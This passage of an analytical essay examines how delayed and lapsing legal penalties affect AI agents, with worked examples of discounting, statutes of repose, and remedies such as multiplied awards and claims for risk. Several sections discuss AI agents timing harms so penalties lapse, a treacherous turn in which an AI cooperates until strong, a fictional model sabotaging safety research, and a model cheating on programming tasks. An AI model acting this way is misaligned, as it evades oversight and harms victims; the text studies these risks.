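Training may narrow this gap. Bansal and colleagues trained an open Qwen model to continue earlier runs from the middle, rewarding it when it finished with more profit than the original agent. In a business it had not seen, the model withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per run on average, down from 5.8. It was no better at recognising that empty shelves hide lost sales, so the improvement came from following through more consistently. The effect on profit was too uncertain to count as a clear gain.

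### An experiment that varies the delay

The toner experiment could be adapted to test delay directly. The assistant would choose between the same vendors, but the note would state whether the company must pay the fine immediately or in one, five, 20 or 34 years. The note would also give the chance of payment as a number, which the researchers would keep fixed while varying the size of the fine. For each delay, they would look for the fine at which a model chose a certified vendor half the time.

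Suppose payment is certain and the extra cost of compliance is still $2,400. If the fine is due in 20 years, a model that discounts at 3% should start complying when the fine reaches about $4,300, one that discounts at 10% at about $16,100, and one that discounts at 35% at about $970,000. If no fine due after a certain date changes the model's choice, its planning horizon probably ends before that date. If the model complies at every delay and every fine, it may be following the rule without weighing the penalty. Researchers could check this by replacing the fine with an ordinary contractual charge, so that there is no rule to obey.

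The researchers would need to rule out several other explanations. A model might discount a late fine because the company may no longer exist by then, so they could add to the note that a bank guarantees payment. If the model also gives weight to harm to the victims, the date of the illness would matter as well as the date of the fine, so the researchers could vary the two dates separately. They could also tell some assistants to minimise this year's costs and others to maximise profit over 30 years, to test whether an agent adopts its principal's time horizon.

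The assistant should place an order through a simulated purchasing system instead of saying what it would do. Ozer and Nti found that GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas but then cheated in 103 of 120 programming tasks. The experiment would also need more than 25 trials per condition. When a model complies about half the time, the margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points with 25 trials and 7 with 200.

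Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since Ozer and Nti spent only $14.23 on the 600 programming tasks in their main test. Testing a penalty on the agent itself would be harder, because a simulated fine takes nothing from the model. The toner experiment could therefore show only how an agent weighs its principal's losses. Testing whether the threat of a court award would restrain an A-corp would require an agent that controlled real assets and expected to need them years later.

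## Timing a harm so that the penalty lapses

An agent that knows when penalties weaken can choose a harm that takes longer to appear, or put off a harmful act until the penalty for it has fallen. A patient agent gives more weight to late penalties, but is also more willing to wait for a penalty to fall.

### Choosing a slower harm

A statute of repose cuts the penalty to zero at its deadline, so an agent can gain by choosing a harm that appears just after that deadline. Suppose the manufacturer's agent can also buy a third coating. It saves $0.6 million instead of $1 million and does the same $20 million of harm, but the illnesses appear in year 26 instead of year 20. The repose period is 25 years, and the manufacturer is certain to pay every claim that victims bring in time. The table shows what each coating is worth to the manufacturer in year 0, compared with buying the safer one.

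| Discount rate | Cheaper coating, illness in year 20 | Slower coating, no deadline | Slower coating, 25-year deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −$10.1 million | −$8.7 million | +$0.6 million |
| 10% | −$1.97 million | −$1.08 million | +$0.6 million |
| 25% | +$0.77 million | +$0.54 million | +$0.6 million |

Without a deadline, an agent that discounts at 3% or 10% buys the safer coating. With the deadline, it buys the slower one, even if that coating would harm ten times as many people, because the penalty would still be zero. An agent that discounts at 25% buys the cheapest coating with or without the deadline, since it gives little weight to a payment in year 20. The deadline therefore changes the choices of fairly patient agents, those with discount rates below about 21.6%, which a late penalty would otherwise have deterred.

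Latencies vary from person to person, which makes a deadline harder to exploit. If the slower coating's illnesses appeared in year 26 on average, with a standard deviation of five years, about 42% of the victims would fall ill before the deadline. At a 3% discount rate, the expected penalty would be about $4.5 million, and the agent would go back to the safer coating. It would choose the slower coating only if the illnesses appeared, on average, in about year 33 or later. The agent would also need to know the latency, and perhaps nobody has measured it for a new substance.

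An agent could favour slow harms without trying to make victims miss the deadline to sue. If it estimated legal costs from past lawsuits, it would find few successful claims over materials whose victims had always sued too late. Those materials would look cheap, so the agent would buy more of them.

Legislators can also extend a deadline. Germany raised its time limit for prosecuting particularly serious tax evasion from five years to ten in 2008, and KPMG Law's *Criminal tax law* (2021) reports a further extension to 15. Both changes followed tax scandals. If the coating manufacturer's agent thought that lawmakers might extend the 25-year period before it ended, the slower coating would again carry an expected penalty. A 6.5% chance of an extension would be enough for the agent to buy the safer coating at a 3% discount rate, but the chance would have to be 36% at a 10% rate.

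### How people respond to deadlines

Tax experiments provide some evidence that people adjust their conduct to time limits. In *Statute of Limitations for Tax Evasion*, Pavel, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) ran a laboratory game in which auditors could also examine earlier periods. They set the limitation period at zero, one, three or six periods, and the results supported their model's prediction that people comply more when the limitation period is longer.

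A longer time limit gives auditors more chances to catch the same false return. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an audit in each period. If an audit covers only the current period, a false return has a 10% chance of being found. If auditors can also look back three periods, the chance is 34%, and if they can look back six, it is 52%. Each additional period adds less than the one before. Pavel and colleagues suggest that a three-year limit best balances compliance and administrative cost.

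People also respond to leniency they expect later. In the experiment described in *Tax amnesties and the insurance effect* (2024), an anticipated amnesty reduced overall tax compliance by about 9% to 10%. The amnesty acted as insurance, because taxpayers could use it if the risk of detection rose. Expecting weaker penalties can therefore encourage people to break a rule now instead of waiting, if those penalties will also apply to past violations.

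It is less clear that people exploit the quiet period after an audit. In *Tax compliance after an audit*, Kasper (2022) found that when taxpayers' reports did not affect who was audited, they thought another audit was less likely after they had just had one. That belief should reduce compliance, and laboratory studies often find a drop after an audit. But Kasper showed that the drop can disappear once the analysis accounts for limits on how much or how little people can report. When people could lower their audit risk by reporting more income, their compliance rose after an audit.

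*Timing Tax Evasion* (2005) offers a theory of when people stop evading tax. If the fine grows with the length of the evasion, the expected cost rises faster and faster while the benefit rises steadily. Suppose evasion saves $100 a year and the total expected fine after *n* years is $10 × *n*². The fifth year adds $90 to the expected fine and the sixth adds $110, so a taxpayer who compares each year's saving with the fine it adds stops after five years.

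Lee and McCrary's study of young offenders in Florida tests timing outside the laboratory, because penalties there rose at an offender's 18th birthday, a date every teenager knew. If offenders had timed their crimes to avoid the higher penalties, they would have committed more just before that birthday and fewer just after, but the study found no clear drop.

All of this evidence concerns individuals, and mostly delays that are short or simulated. It shows that the length of a time limit can affect behaviour, but not that a company has chosen a product because its victims would fall ill too late to sue.

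### Waiting for a weaker penalty

Now suppose that an act brings a gain of 1 whenever an agent does it, but the agent can do it only once. If the agent acts today, the expected penalty is 0.9, so the act is worth 0.1. In three years, the expected penalty will be only 0.3, perhaps because a regulator's budget is due to shrink. If *d* is the agent's yearly discount factor, waiting is worth

*d*³ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7 × *d*³

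At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.51, so the agent waits. At 0.5, waiting is worth 0.09, slightly less than acting now. The agent is indifferent between the two at about 0.52, which corresponds to a discount rate of 91% a year. Even an agent as impatient as the Italian offenders, whose estimated discount factor was 0.74, would wait.

A patient agent will prefer to wait even if it expects only a small drop in the penalty. At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is better for the agent if the later penalty is below 0.86, while at 0.5 the later penalty would have to be below 0.2. If the agent expects the penalty to rise, it has a reason to act immediately.

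The calculation assumes that the agent will still be in use in three years. If it has a yearly chance *h* of being replaced, and gains nothing once replaced, the value of waiting falls to 0.7 × *d*³ × (1 − *h*)³, while the value of acting now stays at 0.1.

| Yearly discount factor | Waiting, no replacement | Waiting, 20% yearly chance of replacement | Waiting, 50% yearly chance of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
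| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent acts now if its yearly chance of being replaced is above 42%. This reasoning applies to an agent with goals of its own. If the manufacturer replaces its purchasing agent and gives the new one the same instructions, the new agent can make the purchase that the old one postponed.

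A penalty high enough to deter an act today may only postpone it. If the expected penalty is now 1.2, acting today loses 0.2, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values waiting three years at 0.51. A myopic agent would do the same without planning to. It would refuse today because the act loses money, and go ahead in three years because the act has become profitable.

### Repeated dealings and the last round

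Patience can also make an agent less likely to do harm, because a patient agent has more to lose by ending a profitable relationship. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use this idea to argue for giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for basic wrongs. They argue that the threat of legal penalties adds no deterrence for a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended), because its owner can already delete it, but that rights would give it something to lose.

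In one model, humans and a misaligned AI are the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each player gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would be better off if neither did.

Contracts let the two sides trade instead, for example computing power for a new vaccine. Each trade is worth 3 to each side. They can keep trading, whereas an attack ends the relationship, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human societies. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian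 shares became more likely to vote for peace.

Their model leaves out discounting, which they say would generally just mean that more trades are needed. That is true only if the players are very patient. With a discount factor *d* for each round, even endless trade is worth no more than 3 / (1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. This allows an annual discount rate of up to about 24% if the two sides trade daily, 3% if they trade weekly, and 0.7% if they trade monthly. The payoffs are only illustrative, but with other payoffs too, frequent trade can keep the peace between players who are too impatient for occasional trade to do so.

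A chance of replacement works the same way. Without any discounting, an AI would prefer peace only if it expected, on average, at least 1,667 more trades, or about four and a half years of trading once a day. Even a very patient AI would attack if it expected humans to attack first, because being attacked without fighting back leaves it with nothing. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade makes peace possible but does not rule out war.

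The argument breaks down when both sides know which round will be the last. Suppose trade will end after 10,000 rounds, and each side keeps what it has already earned. When 1,666 rounds remain, further trade is worth 4,998 and an attack is worth 5,000. Each side can foresee this and would rather attack just before the other does. This reasoning repeats, moving the first attack earlier each time, until neither side can trust the other at the start. An AI is in this position if it knows the date of its retirement or expects humans to cancel its rights on a particular day.

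Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation depends on having no fixed number of rounds, yet in their appendix it survives in a game of exactly three. Each round of trade adds 4 to a player's total, while a successful attack sets the attacker's total to 10, whenever it happens. A player who has traded for two rounds has 8, and would reach 12 by trading again but only 10 by attacking. This result depends on the attack wiping out the attacker's earlier gains. If players kept those gains, attacking in the last round would bring the total to 18. A vaccine already used, or a goal an AI has already achieved, would not disappear after an attack.

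### The treacherous turn

An AI may wait because it expects to become harder to stop. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls the result a treacherous turn. The AI cooperates while it is weak, and does so more reliably as it becomes more capable. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating without warning and pursues its own goals. In the three-year example, the AI's growing power would explain why the expected penalty fell from 0.9 to 0.3.

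Bostrom warns that developers could take years of good behaviour as proof of safety. They might observe that smarter systems cause fewer accidents and conclude that the next one will be safer still. But an AI that is waiting to cause harm behaves as well during those years as one that never will, so developers cannot tell them apart by their records. Weil adds in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a system that waits might do far more damage than one whose misalignment shows early, in a smaller incident that leads its developer to reprogram it or shut it down.

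An AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if it was not waiting for an opportunity. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years, it can do this only by being helpful. Then it becomes capable enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more completely. It may never have planned to deceive anyone before it discovered this method.

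Arbel and colleagues consider whether their AI-run A-corps would make a treacherous turn more likely by giving AI systems resources. They reply that misaligned AI systems would seek resources anyway, and that courts can monitor and seize what an A-corp holds. A lawful way to earn money would also make a turn less attractive. If the AI in the three-year example stood to gain 0.7 by acting in year three but would lose future earnings worth 0.8, it would not act.

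This reply weakens as the AI becomes more powerful. If the AI became powerful enough to have a 50% chance of keeping those earnings, the expected loss would fall to 0.4 and it would again expect to gain by acting. The earnings may also be less secure than the example assumes. Arbel and colleagues note that an A-corp's human owners could take all its assets as dividends and close it if the AI's goals differed from their own. They think owners of a successful A-corp might instead let the AI use some of its assets as a kind of salary.

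Arbel and colleagues also expect other A-corps to help stop one that turned harmful, because the others would benefit from trade and order. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues similarly that secure legal rights would protect AI systems from one another and prevent any single one from seizing control. Both arguments hold only if the others notice in time and have different goals from the harmful one. If many A-corps ran on copies of the same model as the harmful one, they might share its goals and join it. Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps alone would not solve the problem.

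Salib and Goldstein face the related objection that AI rights may only delay a conflict. An AI too weak to win today could use its income to grow stronger and attack later, when people have no chance of defending themselves. They illustrate the incentives with a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side expects to end up with 40%, so each should prefer any peace that gives it more. But if the AI's chance of winning rose to 90% and the war destroyed only 5%, the AI would expect 85.5% and would accept peace only if humans kept less than 14.5%.

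They argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it gained more from war than from peace, because almost any war would bring losses and people could still do some work for it more cheaply than it could itself. They would also require AI systems with rights to accept limits on gaining power. The disagreement is therefore about whether those limits would hold as the AI grew more powerful, and whether people could grow stronger at the same time.

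Humans would face a timing problem too, because a side that is stronger now but expects to be weaker later has a reason to attack first. If an AI expects people to reason this way, waiting becomes more dangerous for it. Salib and Goldstein think trade eases this problem because both sides gain from continuing to trade.

### Bargaining before replacement

A misaligned AI that expects a better model to replace it soon cannot count on growing stronger. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) argues that such an AI might accept a deal. The paper focuses on AIs with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future, either themselves or through a successor that shares their aims.

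Stastny and colleagues give a fictional example set in 2028. A misaligned model called CoCo-Q has the goal of taking power but predicts that an attempt would probably fail. It does most of its work as asked, sabotages some safety research and never attempts a takeover. Nine months later, the company deploys a more capable misaligned model, which eventually takes over. They think that people could have prevented the takeover by making a deal with CoCo-Q.

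Under the deal, the AI would stop its sabotage, show how it is misaligned and help make later models safer. In return, the company would donate to a foundation that would spend the money on the AI's goals, provided they were harmless. A small payment might be enough. If acting today loses 0.2 and the AI has a 90% chance of being replaced each year, waiting three years is worth only about 0.0005, even at a discount factor of 0.9. A deal worth 0.05 would be far better for the AI than either option. The prospect of replacement therefore leads the AI to attack early only if an early attack has a reasonable chance of success.

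One objection, found in Bostrom's account, is that an AI may not mind being replaced if it expects its successor to have similar goals. Stastny and colleagues reply that two misaligned models might well have different goals, particularly if developers changed the training between them. An AI that cared about its own survival would not be satisfied even by a successor with similar goals.

The deal also depends on the AI's patience. The company would hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its promises, which could take years. For an AI with an annual discount factor of 0.9, a payment in ten years would have to be 2.9 times as large as one today to be worth the same. At 0.5, it would have to be 1,024 times as large. The AI must also believe that the company will pay. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore suggests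 prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and check soon.

### Whether present agents plan over years

The direct evidence on how far ahead AI agents plan covers much shorter periods than these arguments require. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems completed software tasks that take experts nearly five hours, and by December 2026 leading agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But the length of a task does not measure how far ahead an agent plans. In the simulated wholesale business that Bansal and colleagues used, most agents failed to act consistently on losses that arrived only weeks later. None of these results shows an agent waiting years to act so that the penalty would be weaker.

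An agent might still time a harm so that the penalty lapses. One that handles delayed losses badly in a fruit and vegetable business might handle them better when its own goals are at stake. A model that forgets each conversation could also behave as if it were waiting, without a plan that lasted for years, by deciding afresh each time that the penalty is still too high.

Researchers could test on a smaller scale whether an agent will wait for a penalty to fall before breaking a rule. They could offer it a simulated violation that is slightly profitable today and tell it that the penalty will be lower next month. A myopic agent would take today's profit, a patient one would wait until next month, and one that respected the rule would refuse both times. If the violation lost money today, the experiment would not distinguish the myopic agent from the patient one, because both would refuse today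 and break the rule next month.

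## Making late penalties count

When a company will pay for a harm late, if at all, the simplest way to restore the penalty's deterrent effect is to raise the award. Courts can also add interest or lift deadlines for claims, and legislators can try to get the harm discovered sooner. With all of these measures, the penalty still comes after the harm.

### Multiplying the award

The usual rule for raising an award, which *Deterrence and Damages* calls the multiplier principle, is to divide the harm by the chance of punishment. If the chance is 25%, the penalty should be four times the harm. This makes up for the chance of escape but ignores delay. If a defendant has a chance *p* of paying, *T* years after the act, and discounts at a yearly rate *r*, the penalty regains the full weight of the harm when

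award = harm × (1 + *r*)^*T* / *p*

The table applies this formula to the $20 million of harm from the coating, with payment in year 20. The 27% column combines a 50% chance of proof with a 54% chance that the manufacturer survives.

| Discount rate | Certain to pay | 50% chance of paying | 27% chance of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 million | $40 million | $74 million |
| 3% | $36 million | $72 million | $133 million |
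| 10% | $135 million | $269 million | $495 million |
| 20% | $767 million | $1.5 billion | $2.8 billion |

A $25 million award is enough to deter an agent that discounts at 10% and has a 27% chance of paying, but that is because the safer coating costs only $1 million more. The full $495 million matters when precautions are more expensive, because it makes the agent willing to spend up to $20 million to prevent the harm. The formula counts future illnesses at full value. If society discounts them at 3%, the right award falls to about $274 million.

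Awards of this size soon exceed what a defendant owns. If the manufacturer will have $50 million in year 20, the expected penalty is worth at most about $2 million in year 0. With a latency of 34 years, the formula gives an award of $2.9 billion.

In the United States, the Constitution sets a second limit. Damages beyond the victims' losses are normally punitive, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a punitive award of 145 times the compensation and held that few awards of ten or more times will be valid. With punitive damages at nine times compensation, the coating's victims could receive $200 million in all. At a 10% discount rate, that is enough only if the chance of paying is at least 67%. FindLaw's *The Supreme Court's Recent Bombshell Punitive Damages Decision* notes that the Court suggested a lower ratio, perhaps one to one, where the compensation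 is already substantial. At one to one, the total would be $40 million, which would offset only about seven years of discounting at 10%, even if payment were certain.

Courts don't use this formula to set punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that deterrence ordinarily justifies them if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Courts instead require outrageous conduct, a condition that Calandrillo (2012) thinks has no economic justification. In one of the PFOA trials, according to Shapira and Zingales, the victims' only expert on the size of the punishment talked mostly about how much money DuPont made per minute.

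A court that wanted to use the multiplier would struggle to estimate *p*. Suppose 20 victims each have a 25% chance of winning, so the court quadruples every award. At least one will almost certainly win, and the publicity may help the rest. If publicity raises their chance to 80%, the manufacturer will pay more than three times the harm.

### Interest from the date of the act

Prejudgment interest is interest that a court adds to an award for the time before its judgment. Knoll and Colon (2005), in *The Calculation of Prejudgment Interest*, treat the unpaid damages as a loan that the defendant has forced the victim to make. The court multiplies the original damages by

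(1 + *r*/*n*)^(*nT*)

where *r* is the yearly interest rate, *n* the number of times a year that interest is compounded, and *T* the number of years. With yearly compounding, this is (1 + *r*)^*T*, the same number by which discounting divides a late penalty. If interest runs from the date of the act at the manufacturer's own discount rate, the two cancel. At 10%, the $20 million grows to $135 million by year 20, which is worth $20 million in year 0. The method works for any latency, and it removes the gain from dragging out a lawsuit.

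Knoll and Colon recommend charging interest at the rate the defendant would pay on an unsecured loan, because the victim bears the same risk as an unsecured lender. At a lower rate, such as the one the US government pays, a defendant could raise money cheaply by injuring people and paying late. But a company may discount at a higher rate than it borrows at. In the table's example, the manufacturer borrows at 6% and discounts at 10%.

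| Interest from year 0 | Award in year 20 | Value in year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $2.97 million |
| 6%, simple | $44 million | $6.5 million |
| 6%, compound | $64 million | $9.5 million |
| 10%, compound | $135 million | $20 million |

Interest can far exceed the damages. The tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany in 1978, and in 1992 a US appeals court awarded $65 million in damages and $148 million in interest. Knoll and Colon calculate that an interest rate one percentage point higher would have added $20 million.

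For latent harms, the main shortcoming of interest is that it starts too late. Courts use interest to put victims where they would have been if the defendant had paid at the time of the injury, so it runs from the injury at the earliest. If the coating's victims fall ill in year 20 and win in year 25, interest covers only five of the 25 years. This makes sense as compensation, since the victims had lost nothing before year 20. Interest from the date of the act would give them $135 million for a $20 million loss, and a court might well treat the excess as punishment and apply the constitutional limit to it. A legislature could avoid overpaying victims by sending the excess to a public fund, but the defendant would still have to be able to pay.

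Even after the injury, the rules on interest are weak. Shapira and Zingales report that most American states cap the rate and that most courts award only simple interest. In the Ohio lawsuits against DuPont, victims could get interest only by showing that they had wanted to settle all along and that the company had never considered it. Shapira and Zingales propose easier conditions, compound interest and a rate equal to the company's cost of debt. Even that rate may be too low, because lenders, unlike injured people, can forbid a borrower to pay large dividends. As an alternative, they suggest that judges restrict dividends and share buybacks before liability is established.

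*On the Judicial Interest Rate* argues that a single court interest rate can also encourage delay, because the two sides have different uses for the money. A manufacturer that earns 10% on its money gains by postponing a debt that grows at 6%, while a sick person who needs the money may settle for much less than the claim is worth.

### When concealment stops the clock

Interest and multipliers don't help victims who are too late to sue. Many legal systems therefore suspend the time limit while the defendant hides the facts. Suppose a 10-year repose period would protect the coating manufacturer, but the law lifts it for concealment. At a 10% discount rate, the penalty's present value rises from zero to $2.97 million, and the agent buys the safer coating if the victims have more than a 34% chance of proving both the concealment and their case.

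British law defines concealment fairly broadly. In *Canada Square Operations Ltd v Potter* (2023), a borrower had paid £3,834 for loan insurance without knowing that the lender kept over 95% of it as commission. She sued 12 years after taking out the loan, although the limit was six. The UK Supreme Court let the claim proceed because the lender had decided not to tell her. Silence can count as concealment even without a duty to speak, but the defendant must have intended to keep the fact secret, and recklessness is not enough. The rule does not extend the ten-year limit on British product liability claims.

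American statutes of repose, which set final deadlines for lawsuits, vary by state. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *CTS v. Waldburger* that courts cannot pause these deadlines just because extraordinary circumstances kept a victim from suing, so any exception has to come from the legislature. Florida has a final deadline even for fraud, and according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2015), the state's highest court noted that the deadline has no provision for suspension and mentioned that documents are lost over time. In *Kish v. AW Chesterton Co* (2006), a Florida appeals court refused to make an exception for latent injuries.

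Connecticut has an exception for fraudulent concealment, but *Hubbard-Hall Inc v. Monsanto Co. et al* (2015) shows how little it covers. A chemical distributor had apparently painted a building in the mid-1950s with paint containing PCBs, toxic compounds that Monsanto manufactured. The federal judge required proof that Monsanto actually knew of material dangers when the distributor used the paint. Monsanto knew by the mid-1970s, but the facts alleged did not show that it knew 20 years earlier. Part of the claim survived the repose period under a different exception, for harm during a product's useful life. That part then failed under a two-year limit on suing, because the distributor had received a report of PCBs in its soil in 1993, far more than two years before it sued.

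A company that never tests a chemical has nothing to conceal, so a rule that depends on actual knowledge can make ignorance profitable. Suppose the manufacturer's AI purchasing agent has read the toxicity data but no person at the company has. A court could treat what the agent read as the manufacturer's knowledge, or it could find that nobody knew, so nobody concealed anything. Under the second approach, a company could protect itself by letting only its software read safety reports.

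### Holding back pay and assets

A penalty on the manufacturer may not reach the manager who approved the purchase and retired before year 20. Companies can try to fix this with deferred pay, which managers earn now but receive years later, and clawbacks, which let a company take back money it has already paid. Both are common in finance. The American bank Wells Fargo reclaimed $75 million from two former executives in 2017, after staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. In 2015, Britain began requiring banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years. That is a long time for a bad loan, but a seven-year clawback on the coating would expire well before year 20.

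Deferred pay may make managers more careful. Rangarajan Sundaram and David Yermack found in 2007 that chief executives whose companies owed them large pensions and other deferred pay tended to run those companies more conservatively. But cautious people may simply prefer such jobs. The caution also concerned the company's own survival, and a manager whose pension depends on that survival has a reason to keep a dangerous product secret.

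The amount at stake has to exceed the bonus. If the manager earns $100,000 for choosing the cheaper coating and the company cancels this bonus when people fall ill, the manager is no worse off than if they had chosen the safer coating, which earned no bonus. The manager could instead receive the bonus immediately but have $1 million of other pay due in year 20, which the company will keep if it has to compensate victims. If the chance of that is 27% and the discount rate is 10%, the expected loss is worth about $40,000 today. The deferred pay would have to be about $2.5 million to outweigh the bonus.

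A purchasing agent has no salary, so an equivalent would have to hold back someone else's money, such as part of the developer's fee or the earnings of an A-corp. An A-corp that set aside $744,000 at the end of each year, at 3% interest, would have $20 million after 20 years. Victims could collect from that money if the owners could not withdraw it or close the company early.

### Bringing harm to light sooner

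Shortening the delay before a penalty is paid can deter harm as much as greatly increasing the award. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if DuPont had paid ten years earlier, its penalties would have been worth $255 million in 1984 instead of $100 million, and the break-even probability would have fallen from 19% to 7.4%. For payment 20 years earlier, they give $746 million and 2.5%. At their own discount rate of 9.8%, these should be about $650 million and 2.9%, which is still a large change.

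DuPont did not pay heavily until roughly 16 years after the facts began to emerge in the early 2000s. Charging interest addresses that part of the delay. For the earlier decades, when only insiders knew the facts, Shapira and Zingales favour paying whistleblowers. The False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the US government sue on its behalf and keep at least 15% of what they recover. No such scheme covers pollution, and the Justice Department left it out of a pilot programme launched in 2024.

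Many people inside DuPont knew about PFOA, and one later said he would not go against the paycheck that supported his family. Shapira and Zingales conjecture that a reward of tens of millions of dollars would have persuaded somebody. That seems plausible, but the reward also has to come early. To an employee who discounts at 10% a year, 15% of a $20 million award paid in year 20 is worth only about $450,000 today. A share of a fine for hiding test results, payable soon after the report, would be a much stronger incentive.

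A company can comply with a duty to report test results by not testing. Shapira and Zingales therefore want courts to order companies to fund independent research into the risks they create. They would also require proof of safety before a company uses a chemical that does not break down, though they concede that Europe's stricter approach has not solved the problem. Directors may also have reasons to stay ignorant. Delaware's courts have begun to count missing records against directors accused of ignoring a critical risk, but the state narrowed shareholders' access to company documents in 2025.

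Penalties for destroying evidence work best when they restore the missing information. In the PFOA litigation, the head of a team that had declared high levels of the chemical acceptable destroyed her notes. The judge ordered a search of her computer, and the recovered files showed that she had originally favoured a limit 150 times stricter. DuPont's leading PFOA toxicologist also destroyed records, so the judge ruled that the jury would be told to draw inferences against DuPont.

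Settlements can also hide evidence. Shapira and Zingales propose taxing settlements that require secrecy, with exemptions for legitimate privacy. Defenders of secret settlements reply that a company will pay more for silence, and that the larger payment also deters harm. This works only if the victim knows how much the secret is worth, and the first person to fall ill from a new chemical rarely knows that.

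### The reward for hiding

Harsher penalties make secrecy more valuable. Suppose the manufacturer has already bought the cheaper coating and can cut its chance of paying from 50% to 10% by hiding the data. At a 10% discount rate, hiding the data is worth $1.2 million if the award is $20 million and $8 million if it is $135 million. DuPont had a company lawyer run workshops on what employees should not write down.

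Higher awards can still be useful. Even if the agent planned from the start to hide the data, a 10% chance of paying $135 million would cost the equivalent of $2 million in year 0, so it would still choose the safer coating. The objection is strongest for a company that discovers the danger after the exposure, when the only decision left is whether to tell anyone.

Lower penalties for companies that come forward could help, as they did when the EPA's 1991 offer brought in 11,000 late reports. But if hiding a harm reduces a company's expected cost from $20 million to $2 million, the company will come forward only if the regulator forgives at least nine-tenths of the penalty. Whistleblower rewards let the regulator forgive less, because they raise the chance that a company that stays silent will be caught.

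### Penalties beyond the horizon

Interest has no effect on an agent that counts only the current year, because it adds to a sum that the agent already ignores. A larger award, suspending a deadline, and holding back assets until year 20 also have no effect on such an agent.

Earlier disclosure helps if it moves the payment inside the agent's planning horizon. If a whistleblower brought the payment forward to year 4, it would affect an agent that looks five years ahead, but not one that looks ahead only to December. A fine this year for withholding toxicity data would affect even the second agent. But that agent could avoid the fine by handing over the data, and could still order the cheaper coating unless somebody read the data in time to stop the order.

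## Legal claims for risk before injury

The manufacturer would face a penalty for the toxic coating much sooner if the 1,000 exposed people could sue before they fell ill. In such a lawsuit, called a claim for risk, each person would seek the expected value of the future injury, which is the damage the illness would do multiplied by the chance of getting it.

Landes and Posner (1984), in *Tort Law as a Regulatory Regime for Catastrophic Personal Injuries*, and Robinson (1985), in *Probabilistic Causation and Compensation for Tortious Risk*, were early supporters of such claims, and David Rosenberg made a related case in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1984. If courts discount the illness at the 3% social rate, each person exposed to the coating can claim

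0.02 × $1 million / 1.03^20 ≈ $11,100

The 1,000 claims total about $11.1 million. The manufacturer would owe that sum now, and the less safe coating would save it only $1 million, so its agent buys the safer one. The manufacturer's own discount rate applies only to the time the lawsuit takes. The table assumes that claims for risk take four years, that courts add no interest and that payment is certain under either rule.

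| Agent | Value in year 0 of claims for illness, paid in year 20 | Value in year 0 of claims for risk, paid in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts at 3% | $11.1 million | $9.8 million |
| Discounts at 10% | $2.97 million | $7.6 million |
| Discounts at 35% | $0.05 million | $3.3 million |
| Counts only the current year | $0 | $0 |

Even an agent as impatient as the Italian offenders would buy the safer coating, but an agent that ignores consequences after December would not, because no court would rule on a claim by then.

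Early claims also make payment more likely. With a 3% yearly chance of disappearing, the manufacturer has an 89% chance of still existing in year 4, compared with 54% in year 20. Claimants also don't have to show which illnesses the coating caused. If the coating raises everyone's risk from 4% to 6%, each person claims for the extra two percentage points. The total is still $11.1 million, whereas the manufacturer would have paid nothing under the more-likely-than-not standard.

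But people can sue early only if they know about the exposure and the danger. DuPont's neighbours knew of neither in 1984. If the data on the coating became public in year 10 and the manufacturer paid immediately, it would owe $14.9 million, worth $5.7 million in year 0 at a 10% discount rate. That is almost twice the value of a penalty in year 20, but half of what the manufacturer would have owed if people had known from the start.

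### When victims race to sue

Critics fear that people would rush to sue before the company's money ran out. Miceli and Segerson used a three-period model to find out when this would happen. In the first period, a company decides how much to spend on care, which lowers the chance of exposing anyone. If an exposure happens, each victim learns their own chance *q* of a later illness that would do damage *D*. They can sue immediately for *qD* or wait. In the last period, some victims fall ill, and any of them who waited can sue for *D*. Every claim succeeds, but each victim who sues pays *c*, and the company has its own legal costs.

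A victim who is sure of being paid in full does better by waiting, because a person who waits pays for a lawsuit only if the illness comes. Suing at exposure is worth *qD* − *c*, while waiting is worth *q*(*D* − *c*). If a lawsuit over the coating costs each side $5,000, and we ignore discounting as the model does, suing at once is worth $15,000 to each person and waiting is worth $19,900.

Victims can end up racing to sue if they doubt that the money will last. Suppose the manufacturer has $22 million. If everyone waits, about 20 people will fall ill and sue, which will cost it $20.1 million in all, so it can pay them. If all 1,000 sue at exposure, it owes $20 million plus $5 million in legal costs. After paying its lawyers, it has $17,000 left for each person, who keeps $12,000 after paying their own lawyers. Anyone who waited gets nothing, so a person who expects the others to sue now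 should sue too, even though everyone would be better off if nobody sued now.

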